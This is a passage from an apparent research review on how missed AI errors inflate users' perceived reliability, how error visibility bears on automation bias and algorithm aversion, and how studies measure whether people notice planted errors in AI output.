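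This could be an effect of visibility, since a person who can easily see a target will also easily see that the aid has missed it. But people may also be responding to what the error implies, because someone who sees an aid miss an obvious target may reasonably doubt that it can detect a faint one. The experiments made errors both easier to notice and stronger evidence that the aid was unreliable, so we cannot determine from them how much each contributed.

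Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, although that was not their aim. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants did not have to find the errors themselves, because they saw the result after guessing whether each attempt would succeed, and a summary at the end included the percentage of errors.

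To measure reliance, the researchers then had participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right one. The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25).

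Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to damage trust more than errors on difficult ones. Papenmeier and colleagues, in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), had found that people judged a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible. The findings may conflict because the errors in the diagram experiment were equally salient, as Anthis and colleagues describe them. If errors on easy tasks usually hurt trust because people notice more of them, the effect should shrink when everyone notices every error.

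That explanation doesn't account for Papenmeier and colleagues' result, where the description of the task itself seems to have mattered. Bids may also be an insensitive measure. Going from 10% to 50% errors should have cut the value of a chance to win $0.50 by about 20 cents for someone who expected the same error rate to continue and did not mind risk, but bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write the prompts for the new diagrams, so their bids may have reflected their view of their own skill as well as the tool's. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered scores slightly more than errors on hard ones. Errors on easy diagrams also lowered bids more among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least after five errors, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

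### How missed errors inflate perceived reliability

In all of these studies, the researchers knew how often the AI was wrong, but a user has to work it out from experience, and an error they miss looks like a success.

Say Ben has asked the assistant for 20 notices and four of them contained a wrong date, so the assistant was right 80% of the time. Ben noticed only one of the four mistakes, a detection rate of 25%. As far as he can tell, 19 of the 20 notices were fine and the assistant is right 95% of the time.

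More generally, if R is the share of outputs that are correct and D is the detection rate, the reliability that a user sees is

1 − (1 − R)D

provided that the user never mistakes a correct output for a wrong one. With R at 0.80 and D at 0.25, this gives 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95.

| Actual reliability | Share of errors noticed | Reliability the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |
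| 80% | 25% | 95% |
| 60% | 25% | 90% |

To someone who chooses tools by trying them out, an assistant that is right 80% of the time but makes subtle mistakes looks better than one that is right 90% of the time but makes obvious ones. A developer who removed only the obvious errors from a product would therefore improve its reputation much more than its accuracy.

The figures also show why researchers need to assess both the sensitivity and the calibration of people's reliability estimates. Estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with the system's real reliability, and well calibrated if they are close to it. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study of automated decision support, assessed both while varying how much experience users had of a system and how noticeable its errors were. If someone notices only a quarter of all errors,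 their estimates can be sensitive but badly calibrated. When the assistant's real reliability drops from 80% to 60%, they see it drop only from 95% to 90%.

*False flags*, correct outputs that a user treats as wrong, can offset the inflation. If Ben also wrongly rejected one in 20 correct notices, the assistant would seem about 91% reliable to him. If he rejected nearly one in five, his estimate would be the correct 80%, but only because his two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out.

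Perceived reliability in turn affects how carefully people check, in the loop that Manzey and colleagues described. A missed error reinforces this loop just as a correct output does. If Ben, impressed by the assistant's apparent 95% reliability, started reading the drafts faster and noticed only one error in ten, the assistant would seem 98% reliable, and he would have even less reason to slow down.

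### Evidence for the feedback loop

The robot videos come closest to a direct test of whether people keep trusting a machine when they miss its errors. Before and after each video, Violette and colleagues' 326 participants bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Scores fell by an average of 3.40 after people watched the robot fumble the bottle, and by 2.46 after they watched it freeze for 15 seconds. But the average score rose by 0.19 after the thermos mistake, which many people took for a success.

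This is what we would expect if people count an unnoticed error as a success, but the average also includes the 58% who did not call the thermos video a success. Anyone who had bet on the robot also lost $2 and could see the loss in their balance, so some people who missed the mistake will have learned of it before betting again. Only about 30 people saw each video, and the overall difference between the five failures fell just short of the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests.

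The stapler result is a bigger problem for the simple version of the argument. Few participants mistook the stapler for a bottle, but scores fell by only 0.67 on average. One participant said they believed in the robot's abilities because it had moved the stapler successfully, but doubted that it would pick up the right item. People can notice an error and still count it as a partial success, so the formula above is evidently too simple in treating every noticed error as a full failure.

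Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people don't find out about errors. After answering 30 questions, participants discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

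People who spent several minutes arguing with a consistently wrong assistant learned surprisingly little about it. However, the questions were hard and many tempted people towards the wrong answer, so this is close to the worst case for D. The experiment also suggests a correction to the idea of a loop. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. It did not grow as people gained experience with a helpful assistant. If that is typical, missed errors may mainly stop reliance from falling, and there may be little rise to observe.

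Researchers have long found that automation failures lower trust more than successes raise it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an early experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell much further when it failed. A failure that goes unnoticed looks like a success, so it gives people a weak reason to trust the system more instead of a strong reason to trust it less. Noticing errors seems to affect behaviour as well as ratings, both in the life-support experiments and in the research summarised in *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in AI-based personnel selection.

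The same inequality may explain a finding that seems to contradict the argument. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and react strongly to any mistake. Suppose a user gives every noticed error four times the weight of a success, and counts unnoticed errors as successes. If an aid is right 80% of the time and the user notices every error, they would estimate its reliability at 50%. If they notice only a quarter of the errors, they would estimate it at about 83%. The same person could therefore judge an aid with obvious errors much too harshly, and one with subtle errors about right or too generously. The factor of four is invented, but the example shows that people could underestimate automation in experiments with visible errors and still overestimate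 it elsewhere. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* cites a case of overestimation, in which people without expertise often accepted a classifier's wrong labels as valid and so thought it more accurate than it was.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found that people thought a system was getting better or worse even when its accuracy was constant. In their first experiment, people reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Every group thought that it became less accurate over time, and people who had to correct the boxes gave it lower accuracy ratings than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. In two further experiments, the system sorted texts by topic, and people adjusted the list of words that it treated as relevant. They thought that this system became more accurate, and correcting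 it did not lower their opinion of it.

Visibility might explain the contrast, since a misplaced box is easy to see, while the right list of words is partly a matter of taste. But images and texts differ in many other ways, and Honeycutt and colleagues stress the difference between objective and subjective feedback. Visibility alone would not explain the drift in perceived accuracy either. If accuracy and the detection rate were both constant, perceived accuracy should settle at the wrong level. The drift suggests that people got better or worse at noticing errors, or that they gave more weight to recent ones.

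Anthis and colleagues expect low salience to make people rely on the tool less, which is the opposite of the effect described here. They propose an experiment in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. Their participants would still know that errors were happening but couldn't tell when to expect the next one, and that uncertainty could well put them off. Ben doesn't have that uncertainty because he doesn't know about most of the errors.

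### Noticing that an aid has got worse

People also have to notice when a familiar system becomes less reliable, for instance after an update. Tan, Xu and Ma studied this in 2026 with 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought it had got worse. Larger drops led to earlier and more accurate reports. People who started with the more reliable aid were slower but more accurate.

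A reanalysis of the same data by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how large a drop had to be before there was a 50% chance that someone had reported it. After 40 trials, the answer was about ten points for both aids. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that had started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that had started at 90%. (The estimates for 20 trials are above 15 points, well outside the range that the experiment tested.)

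It would be easy to conclude that a good track record makes people blind to decline. The fitted curves suggest something more complicated. They imply these chances that a typical participant would have reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials:

| Starting reliability | No drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Even with no drop, a typical participant had nearly a one-in-three chance of reporting that the less reliable aid had got worse. People who used it needed a smaller drop before reporting one, largely because they were more inclined to report one anyway. Those with the more reliable aid were better at telling a real drop from none, partly because a fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15, which stands out more against ordinary variation than a rise from 25 to 30.

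Even attentive users therefore need many trials to detect a small decline, and may report one that never happened.

Subtle errors make a drop in an aid's reliability even harder to detect. If users notice only a quarter of the aid's mistakes, a drop from 90% to 85% reliability raises the number they can expect to notice in 100 trials from 2.5 to 3.75. Few people would conclude from about one extra mistake that the aid had become less reliable.

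## How unnoticed errors distort comparisons of human and AI decisions

Suppose Anna and Ben's town wants to know whether its staff trust AI drafts more than drafts by colleagues. It prepares 100 notices, each with one wrong fact, and shows every notice to some staff as an AI draft and to others as a colleague's. If staff accept more of the wrong notices when they are labelled as AI drafts, they may be deferring more to the AI, or they may only have noticed fewer of the errors.

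When people accept every error they miss (u = 1), the formula for the acceptance rate simplifies to

A = 1 − D(1 − r)

where D(1 − r) is the share of errors that people both notice and reject. Two sources can therefore have the same A even when D and r are both different.

### Three distortions in numbers

The table shows what could happen to the town's 100 wrong notices in two imaginary versions of the experiment.

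| | Label | Noticed | Accepted without noticing | Accepted after noticing | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | AI (D = 0.30, r = 0.10) | 30 | 70 | 3 | 73% |
| | Human (D = 0.60, r = 0.10) | 60 | 40 | 6 | 46% |
| Hidden difference | AI (D = 0.60, r = 0.40) | 60 | 40 | 24 | 64% |
| | Human (D = 0.40, r = 0.10) | 40 | 60 | 4 | 64% |

In the false difference, staff accept one in ten of the wrong notices whose errors they detect, whether they think a person or an AI wrote them. They detect errors 30 percentage points less often under the AI label. Since they reject 90% of the wrong notices they detect, this difference in detection accounts for the entire 27-percentage-point gap in acceptance (0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27).

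In the hidden difference, staff notice more errors under the AI label but are four times as likely to let through an error they have noticed. The two differences cancel out, so a researcher who knew only A would conclude that the label had no effect on anyone.

A third distortion arises when there is no answer key and errors are counted only if reviewers catch them. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of its notices wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, while colleagues get 8% wrong and reviewers catch 80%. The reviewers will record errors in 4% of the assistant's notices and 6.4% of the colleagues', so the assistant will seem clearly better even though it makes more mistakes. If reviewers correct everything they catch, 6% of the assistant's notices will still be wrong when they go out, compared with 1.6% of the colleagues'.

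With these error rates, the ranking reverses whenever reviewers catch less than 64% of the assistant's errors, since 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.08 × 0.80. If reviewers also wrongly marked 3% of the assistant's correct notices as mistaken, its recorded error rate would rise to 6.7%. The assistant would then correctly rank below the colleagues, but only because the false flags offset some of the missed errors.

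To judge whether a real comparison has any of these problems, we need to know how participants learned about the errors. In some experiments the researchers told participants about the errors, in others the errors were in plain view, and in others participants had to find the errors themselves.

### When researchers point out the errors

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm even when the algorithm does better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people and a statistical model forecast how well business students had done, based on their applications. In the first of five studies, with 361 participants, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the students' real results. Others got the same feedback on their own forecasts, on both, or on neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own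 would determine their bonus in the next round.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. In the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. The effect also appeared when people forecast how states ranked by number of airline passengers, where the model's errors were about half as large as theirs.

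Participants in these studies did not have to find errors, because the feedback showed how far off each forecast was. In effect, D was 1 for both the model and the human, so a difference in detection cannot explain why people gave up on the model more readily. The effect persisted when they had to choose between the model and another participant, which suggests that it was not just a matter of people excusing their own mistakes. In that study, though, confidence in the model did not fall much more than confidence in the human. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among those who saw only the model's results, and confidence in the human fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among those who saw only the human's.

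In the first study, people who had seen no results estimated that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had seen only the model's results estimated 28%. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the actual figure was about 18%. Seeing the model's errors therefore made people's beliefs about it more accurate, even though it led them to a worse choice. They also overestimated their own accuracy, and the model was still the better choice.

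Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told participants about the errors directly. Each of the 1,199 participants read one of two scenarios. In one, a college tested its admissions process, and a human officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who had gone on to drop out. In the other, a company tested its quality control, and a human or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Participants had to answer questions about the scenario correctly before they could continue, so they presumably all knew about the errors.

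The researchers also varied whether humans or algorithms were the conventional choice, which was described as having been in use for ten years and by 85% of the industry. Participants judged the algorithm's errors more harshly in both cases, but the gap was smaller when algorithms were conventional. On a six-point scale of how serious and worrying the admissions errors were, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the human's 4.23 when humans were conventional, compared with 4.91 and 4.60 when algorithms were.

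Participants also recommended either humans or algorithms for future use. The table shows how many recommended the kind of decision-maker that had just made the errors.

| Scenario | Conventional choice | Recommended humans after human errors | Recommended algorithms after algorithmic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Humans | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Humans | 48% | 6% |
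| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

These recommendations are harder to interpret than the ratings of seriousness. If humans normally make the decisions, recommending an algorithm that has just failed a test means replacing a system that works. Few people would do that, whatever they thought of algorithms. The ratings still show that people can judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same known error.

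Neither set of experiments measured r. Participants chose a forecaster for later rounds or judged a fictional one, but did not decide whether to accept a particular output that they knew was wrong.

### When the error is in plain view

Researchers in Berlin ran three online experiments in 2020 and 2021 in which participants got advice on ten cases from an AI, an older kind of decision support system, or an experienced human colleague. The tasks were to assess loan applications, simulated X-rays and containers at a chemical plant. For half the participants, the seventh piece of advice was obviously wrong. In the loan task, for example, the advice was to grant a full loan to an applicant with no job and a lot of debt.

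All the information that participants needed to spot the error was on the screen. Even so, 77 of the roughly 450 people who got the bad advice followed it exactly. The researchers excluded them, explaining that they couldn't separate a lack of attention from too much trust. This is the difference between Ben and Anna, and it remained a problem even with an error that the researchers had made as obvious as they could. (Excluding these people could also bias the comparison, if one kind of adviser had more of them than another.)

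Those who remained trusted the human colleague more than the AI in every experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 85 for the colleague and 76 for the AI in the loan experiment, 83 and 66 for X-rays, and 79 and 67 for the chemical plant. The error generally lowered trust, but the researchers found no sign that it did so more for the AI than for the colleague. They had expected a larger drop for the AI because earlier research suggested that people expect machines to be flawless.

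The result therefore conflicts with the idea that people forgive humans more easily, possibly because the researchers described the colleague as an expert, whereas the human in the forecasting studies was an ordinary participant. People preferred the human whether or not they had seen an error, so differences in error detection are unlikely to explain the preference.

### When people have to find the error

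In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each plane, which was partly hidden. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

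The main outcome was how often people switched. When the adviser was thoroughly tested, people switched more often after advice from the human analyst, but when it was still in testing, they switched more often after advice from the AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice also varied with experience. It was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

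Switching is an awkward measure of automation bias, however, because it includes people who rightly took good advice and leaves out many accepted errors. If someone mistakes a hostile plane for a friendly one and the AI then makes the same mistake, they keep their answer and the researchers record no switch, even though the person has accepted a wrong output. This probably happened often, since participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Many of them would have been unable to tell whether the advice was wrong.

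This weakness matters less for the comparison between AI and human advice. Participants gave their first answer before they saw the recommendation, and the adviser was assigned at random, so people in each group should have been equally good at recognising the planes. The weakness matters more when researchers compare different kinds of people.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the rates for wrong advice alone are about twice as high. After adjusting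 for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues put them at 18.2% and 8.3%.

They suggest that the cadets' training may have taught them to trust AI more appropriately. But the cadets were also much better at recognising planes, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. Someone who recognises a plane is more likely to realise that the advice is wrong, whatever they think of AI, so the cadets may simply have had a higher D.

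The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the comparison was adjusted for practice scores, which is some evidence against this explanation. The scores also did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. If everyone in the public sample had the same ability, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Adjusting for such noisy scores can remove only a small part of a real difference in skill.

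Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, which they treat as algorithm aversion. They count 1,592 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,560 or so we would expect from 702 people with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. "Following" advice meant switching to it, so someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the reported rejections probably include many such cases. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

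Neither the cadets nor the public in this comparison switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst.

### Can visibility reconcile algorithm aversion with automation bias?

Some research finds that people trust algorithms too much, and other research finds that they trust them too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes these as opposing phenomena, automation bias and algorithm aversion. It defines algorithm aversion as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong, and automation bias as following them despite available contrary information that is "unnoticed or unconsidered". These definitions suggest that both findings could be true, because people who show algorithm aversion know about the tool's errors, while those who show automation bias often don't.

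The same person could easily do both. Ben might use the assistant happily for a year, sending out a wrong date every few weeks. Then a reader writes in about the bridge, and Ben checks his old notices, finds ten more mistakes and decides to write everything himself, even though he gets more dates wrong than the assistant does. A researcher who studied Ben before the letter would find automation bias, and one who studied him afterwards would find algorithm aversion, though he was never willing to accept an error he knew about.

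Several findings fit this account. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant that was always wrong was much less persuasive when people learned the correct answers. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes earlier work in which algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice from algorithms, weakened when people saw a series of individual results instead of an average, perhaps because a series makes each mistake harder to overlook.

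However, visibility can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the study by Tariq and colleagues knew equally well about the human's and the algorithm's errors, yet judged the algorithm more harshly. The size of this difference depended on whether the human or the algorithm was the conventional choice, which is unrelated to how noticeable the errors were. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that some people avoided the model without having seen it make a mistake, while others still chose it after seeing its mistakes.

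Evidence on the effect of error size is mixed. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two forecasting experiments in which aversion disappeared as the AI's errors got smaller or the human's got larger. The visibility account predicts this because smaller errors are harder to notice, but people who noticed every error and preferred the better forecaster would behave the same way. However, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans after an error, however severe it was. If aversion depended mainly on noticing errors, severe errors should usually reduce trust more.

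Some of the apparent conflict may arise because people tend to keep their first answer. Suppose someone can't tell good advice from bad and keeps their first answer 70% of the time when an AI disagrees. They will reject 70% of the correct advice that contradicts them and follow 30% of the wrong advice. A researcher could call the first figure algorithm aversion and the second automation bias, but both come from the same habit, which doesn't require any feelings about algorithms.

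The visibility of errors therefore seems to explain a good deal about when people turn against an algorithm, but much less about why they would judge it more harshly than a human for an error they know both have made.

### When the label changes how hard people check

Differences in detection can be an effect of the label, not just a nuisance that a careful researcher would remove. In the town's experiment, staff saw the same notices under both labels. If the town assigned the labels at random, and staff noticed 30% of the errors under one label and 60% under the other, the label must have caused the difference.

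Some evidence suggests that labels can do this. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. Everyone judged comments from the same pool, but some people read that a human had written them, others that an AI had, and others that the two had written them together. A control group saw no label.

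| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label, so the human labels did not make people more lenient in general. People who saw those labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked less carefully. The AI label made little difference compared with no label. Nahar and colleagues measured ratings, not whether people noticed the fallacies, so people may have noticed a fallacy and forgiven it. But if the ratings do reflect detection, people missed more errors when they thought the author was human, which is the opposite of the false difference described above.

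Studies of programmers also suggest that people look harder at AI output. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Humans had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written and switched the labels so that each passage appeared both ways. When the code was complex, people looked at the passages labelled as AI-written for up to 60% longer. Their eye movements were no more thorough, though, and the researchers did not measure whether people found more of the faults, so we don't know whether D went up.

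*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a result closer to detection, in which people who knew that code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and were better at repairing it. It also warns that people may stop noticing the AI label once nearly every change carries it. An effect on checking seen in a one-hour experiment could therefore disappear in an office where everyone uses AI.

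Labels can also change where people look. In an earlier study that Khojah and colleagues summarise, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they thought a machine had written the code. They might then catch more of the errors that tests expose and fewer of the others, so a label's effect on D could depend on which errors the researchers planted.

If labels do affect checking, researchers need to separate two quantities. The *total effect* of a source label is how much the label alone changes A, including through any change in how hard people look. The *effect after noticing* is how much the label changes r. In the false difference, the total effect of the AI label is 27 points and the effect after noticing is zero. In the hidden difference, the total effect is zero, but the label raises r by 30 points.

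We can trace how the hidden difference cancels out. Changing the label from human to AI raises D from 0.40 to 0.60, which on its own would lower acceptance from 64% to 46%. Raising r from 0.10 to 0.40 then brings it back up to 64%. (If we change r first, acceptance rises by 12 points and then falls by 12, so the size of each part depends on the order.)

The right measure depends on the research question. A psychologist who wants to know whether people knowingly defer to machines needs to measure how labelling advice as AI or human affects the decisions of people who have noticed an error. This is difficult to estimate even in a randomised experiment, because the people who notice errors under one label may differ from those who notice them under the other. If the AI and the human also make different errors, part of the difference in detection rates will come from the errors rather than the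 label. A researcher interested in the label therefore has good reason to make the errors equally hard to spot.

But the town wants to know what effect labelling drafts as AI-written will have. If the label makes staff check less, their lower detection rate is part of that effect, so a researcher shouldn't adjust for it. In the false-difference case, adjusting for it would reduce the estimated effect to zero. The town would conclude that the label was harmless, start using it, and send out 27 more wrong notices for every 100 drafts that contain a mistake.

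## How researchers measure whether an error was noticed

To learn whether labelling drafts as AI-written makes staff look less closely or defer more, the town has to find out which factual errors they noticed. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers infer it from actions such as correcting a date, opening a source or remarking that a number looks odd. But people sometimes do these things without noticing an error, or notice one and do none of them.

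### Planting the errors

Researchers usually begin by adding errors to AI output, so that they know where the errors are. The town could start with 20 fully fact-checked notices and change one fact in each of five. The changes should resemble mistakes that the assistant really makes. After pretesting the altered notices on other staff, the town would mix them with the 15 accurate ones in a different random order for each participant and record that order. It would log what participants flagged and changed in every notice, accurate or not.

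In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) showed participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. Experts had already established the correct values. The researchers wrote the wrong ones by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same dataset. Each participant saw ten tables. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, to test the effect of first impressions, which made no real difference. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their values were wrong.

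Participants caught 82% of the typing errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77% of the values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a definition from the tutorial, although the definitions were also at the bottom of every screen. The detection rate in a planted-error study therefore depends partly on which errors the researchers choose to plant. In this experiment, D would have been about 82% if they had planted only typing errors and about 31% if they had planted only definition errors.

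Researchers need to choose the accurate items as carefully as the wrong ones. One of the correct values came from a BlackBerry report, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly, while the rest flagged it as an error. Judging it correctly required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. It was apparently one of three correct values that counted, so it alone would add about 26 percentage points to the average rate of false flags. Beck and colleagues accept that a different report could have been more informative.

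Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, used experts to guard against this kind of problem. A panel of seven doctors and pharmacists advised on nine patient cases, each with exactly one medicine that the patient should not have had. Another pharmacist rated how dangerous these mistakes were and judged one potentially lethal. The researchers chose all the other medicines to be unambiguously safe, so that refusing to prescribe one was clearly a mistake.

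### What counts as a catch

Even with a sound answer key, researchers have to decide what a person must do to count as having noticed an error. In their 2025 experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients, Biro and colleagues judged this by the message the doctor finally sent. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained an error. On average, they missed the error in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four.

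Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the error in each of the four drafts: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians changed nothing, so 55% to 65% changed something. At most 35% removed the error, so at least four physicians must have edited the text and left the mistake in. Counting any edit as detection would have put D at around 60%, although the physicians fixed only about a third of the errors. Counting fixes is better, but it still can't distinguish a physician who overlooked the signs of a blood clot from one who wondered about them and decided that the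 AI was probably right.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured whether people noticed errors by comparing their written feedback with a list of planted faults. They gave 214 participants five writing projects, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each project, an AI had prepared a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, so differences between participants could not come from the AI's output. In three of the projects, the plan had a planted fault that carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The other two had no planted faults. Participants wrote feedback on each project and could earn a bonus if it was good.

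| Experiment | Wrong and correct items per person | What counted as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 wrong and 14 correct drafts | The message no longer contained the error |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 wrong and 3 correct values | The person marked the value as incorrect |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 3 faulty and 2 clean projects | The written feedback identified the fault |
| Lyell and colleagues | 1 dangerous medicine in each of 9 cases, the rest safe | The person left the medicine out or made it safe |

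Written feedback shows what a person objected to. Suppose someone rejects the plan for the council minutes because of its tone and never mentions the missing step. Under Ghosh and colleagues' definitions, this feedback is inaccurate because it does not identify the planted fault, but the person did not overrely on the AI, since they rejected the plan. A researcher who recorded only whether people accepted the plan would count this rejection as a success.

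The experiment compared prompts that make people think about a plan before they judge it. People who had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps accepted faulty work least often, and people who had to imagine a step failing accepted it most often. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the findings on feedback accuracy conflict. In the raw figures, the assumption prompt led to the most accurate feedback, but in a statistical model that adjusted for the task and the participant, it led to the least accurate. People also did worse on the faulty projects than on the clean ones in the raw figures, but better in the model. Both reversals would make sense if the model had treated inaccurate feedback as the outcome, so a coding mix-up is one possible explanation.

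### Why false flags matter

A participant who flags everything will catch every planted error. A high detection rate is therefore evidence that participants noticed the errors only if they also left correct output unflagged, so researchers have to report false flags along with catches.

In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a correction missed more errors, which looks like a fall in D. But they also flagged fewer of the correct values, so they were more reluctant to flag anything, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors). The false flags count against the idea that these participants simply got worse at telling right values from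 wrong ones, but they can't show whether participants kept doubts to themselves or checked less.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also flagged more correct output as wrong. They were more accurate overall, so their advantage was real, but some of their extra catches probably came from being readier to flag output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes signal detection theory for tests in which people check AI output. This method needs both the rate of caught errors and the rate of false flags to separate the ability to recognise errors from the readiness to flag output.

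False flags also give an idea of how often people avoid an error without noticing it. In the prescribing study, 120 medical students worked through some cases with software that warned of dangerous prescriptions and others without it. Without the software, they missed 49% of the dangerous medicines. They also failed to prescribe a safe medicine, which the researchers used for comparison, in about 7% of cases. Some may have wrongly suspected it, and others may have forgotten to enter it. Presumably they sometimes forgot to enter a dangerous medicine too, which Lyell and colleagues would have counted as a catch.

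To estimate false flags well, a study needs a reasonable number of correct items. Ghosh and colleagues had two clean projects, and one was a warm-up in which people reviewed a 45-word library notice. Small numbers of errors also make it hard to compare individuals. A physician with a one-in-three chance of catching each error would miss all four about a fifth of the time, and could seem much less attentive than an equally attentive colleague who happened to catch two. Peh and colleagues point out that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a reliable score requires many tasks.

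### Clicks

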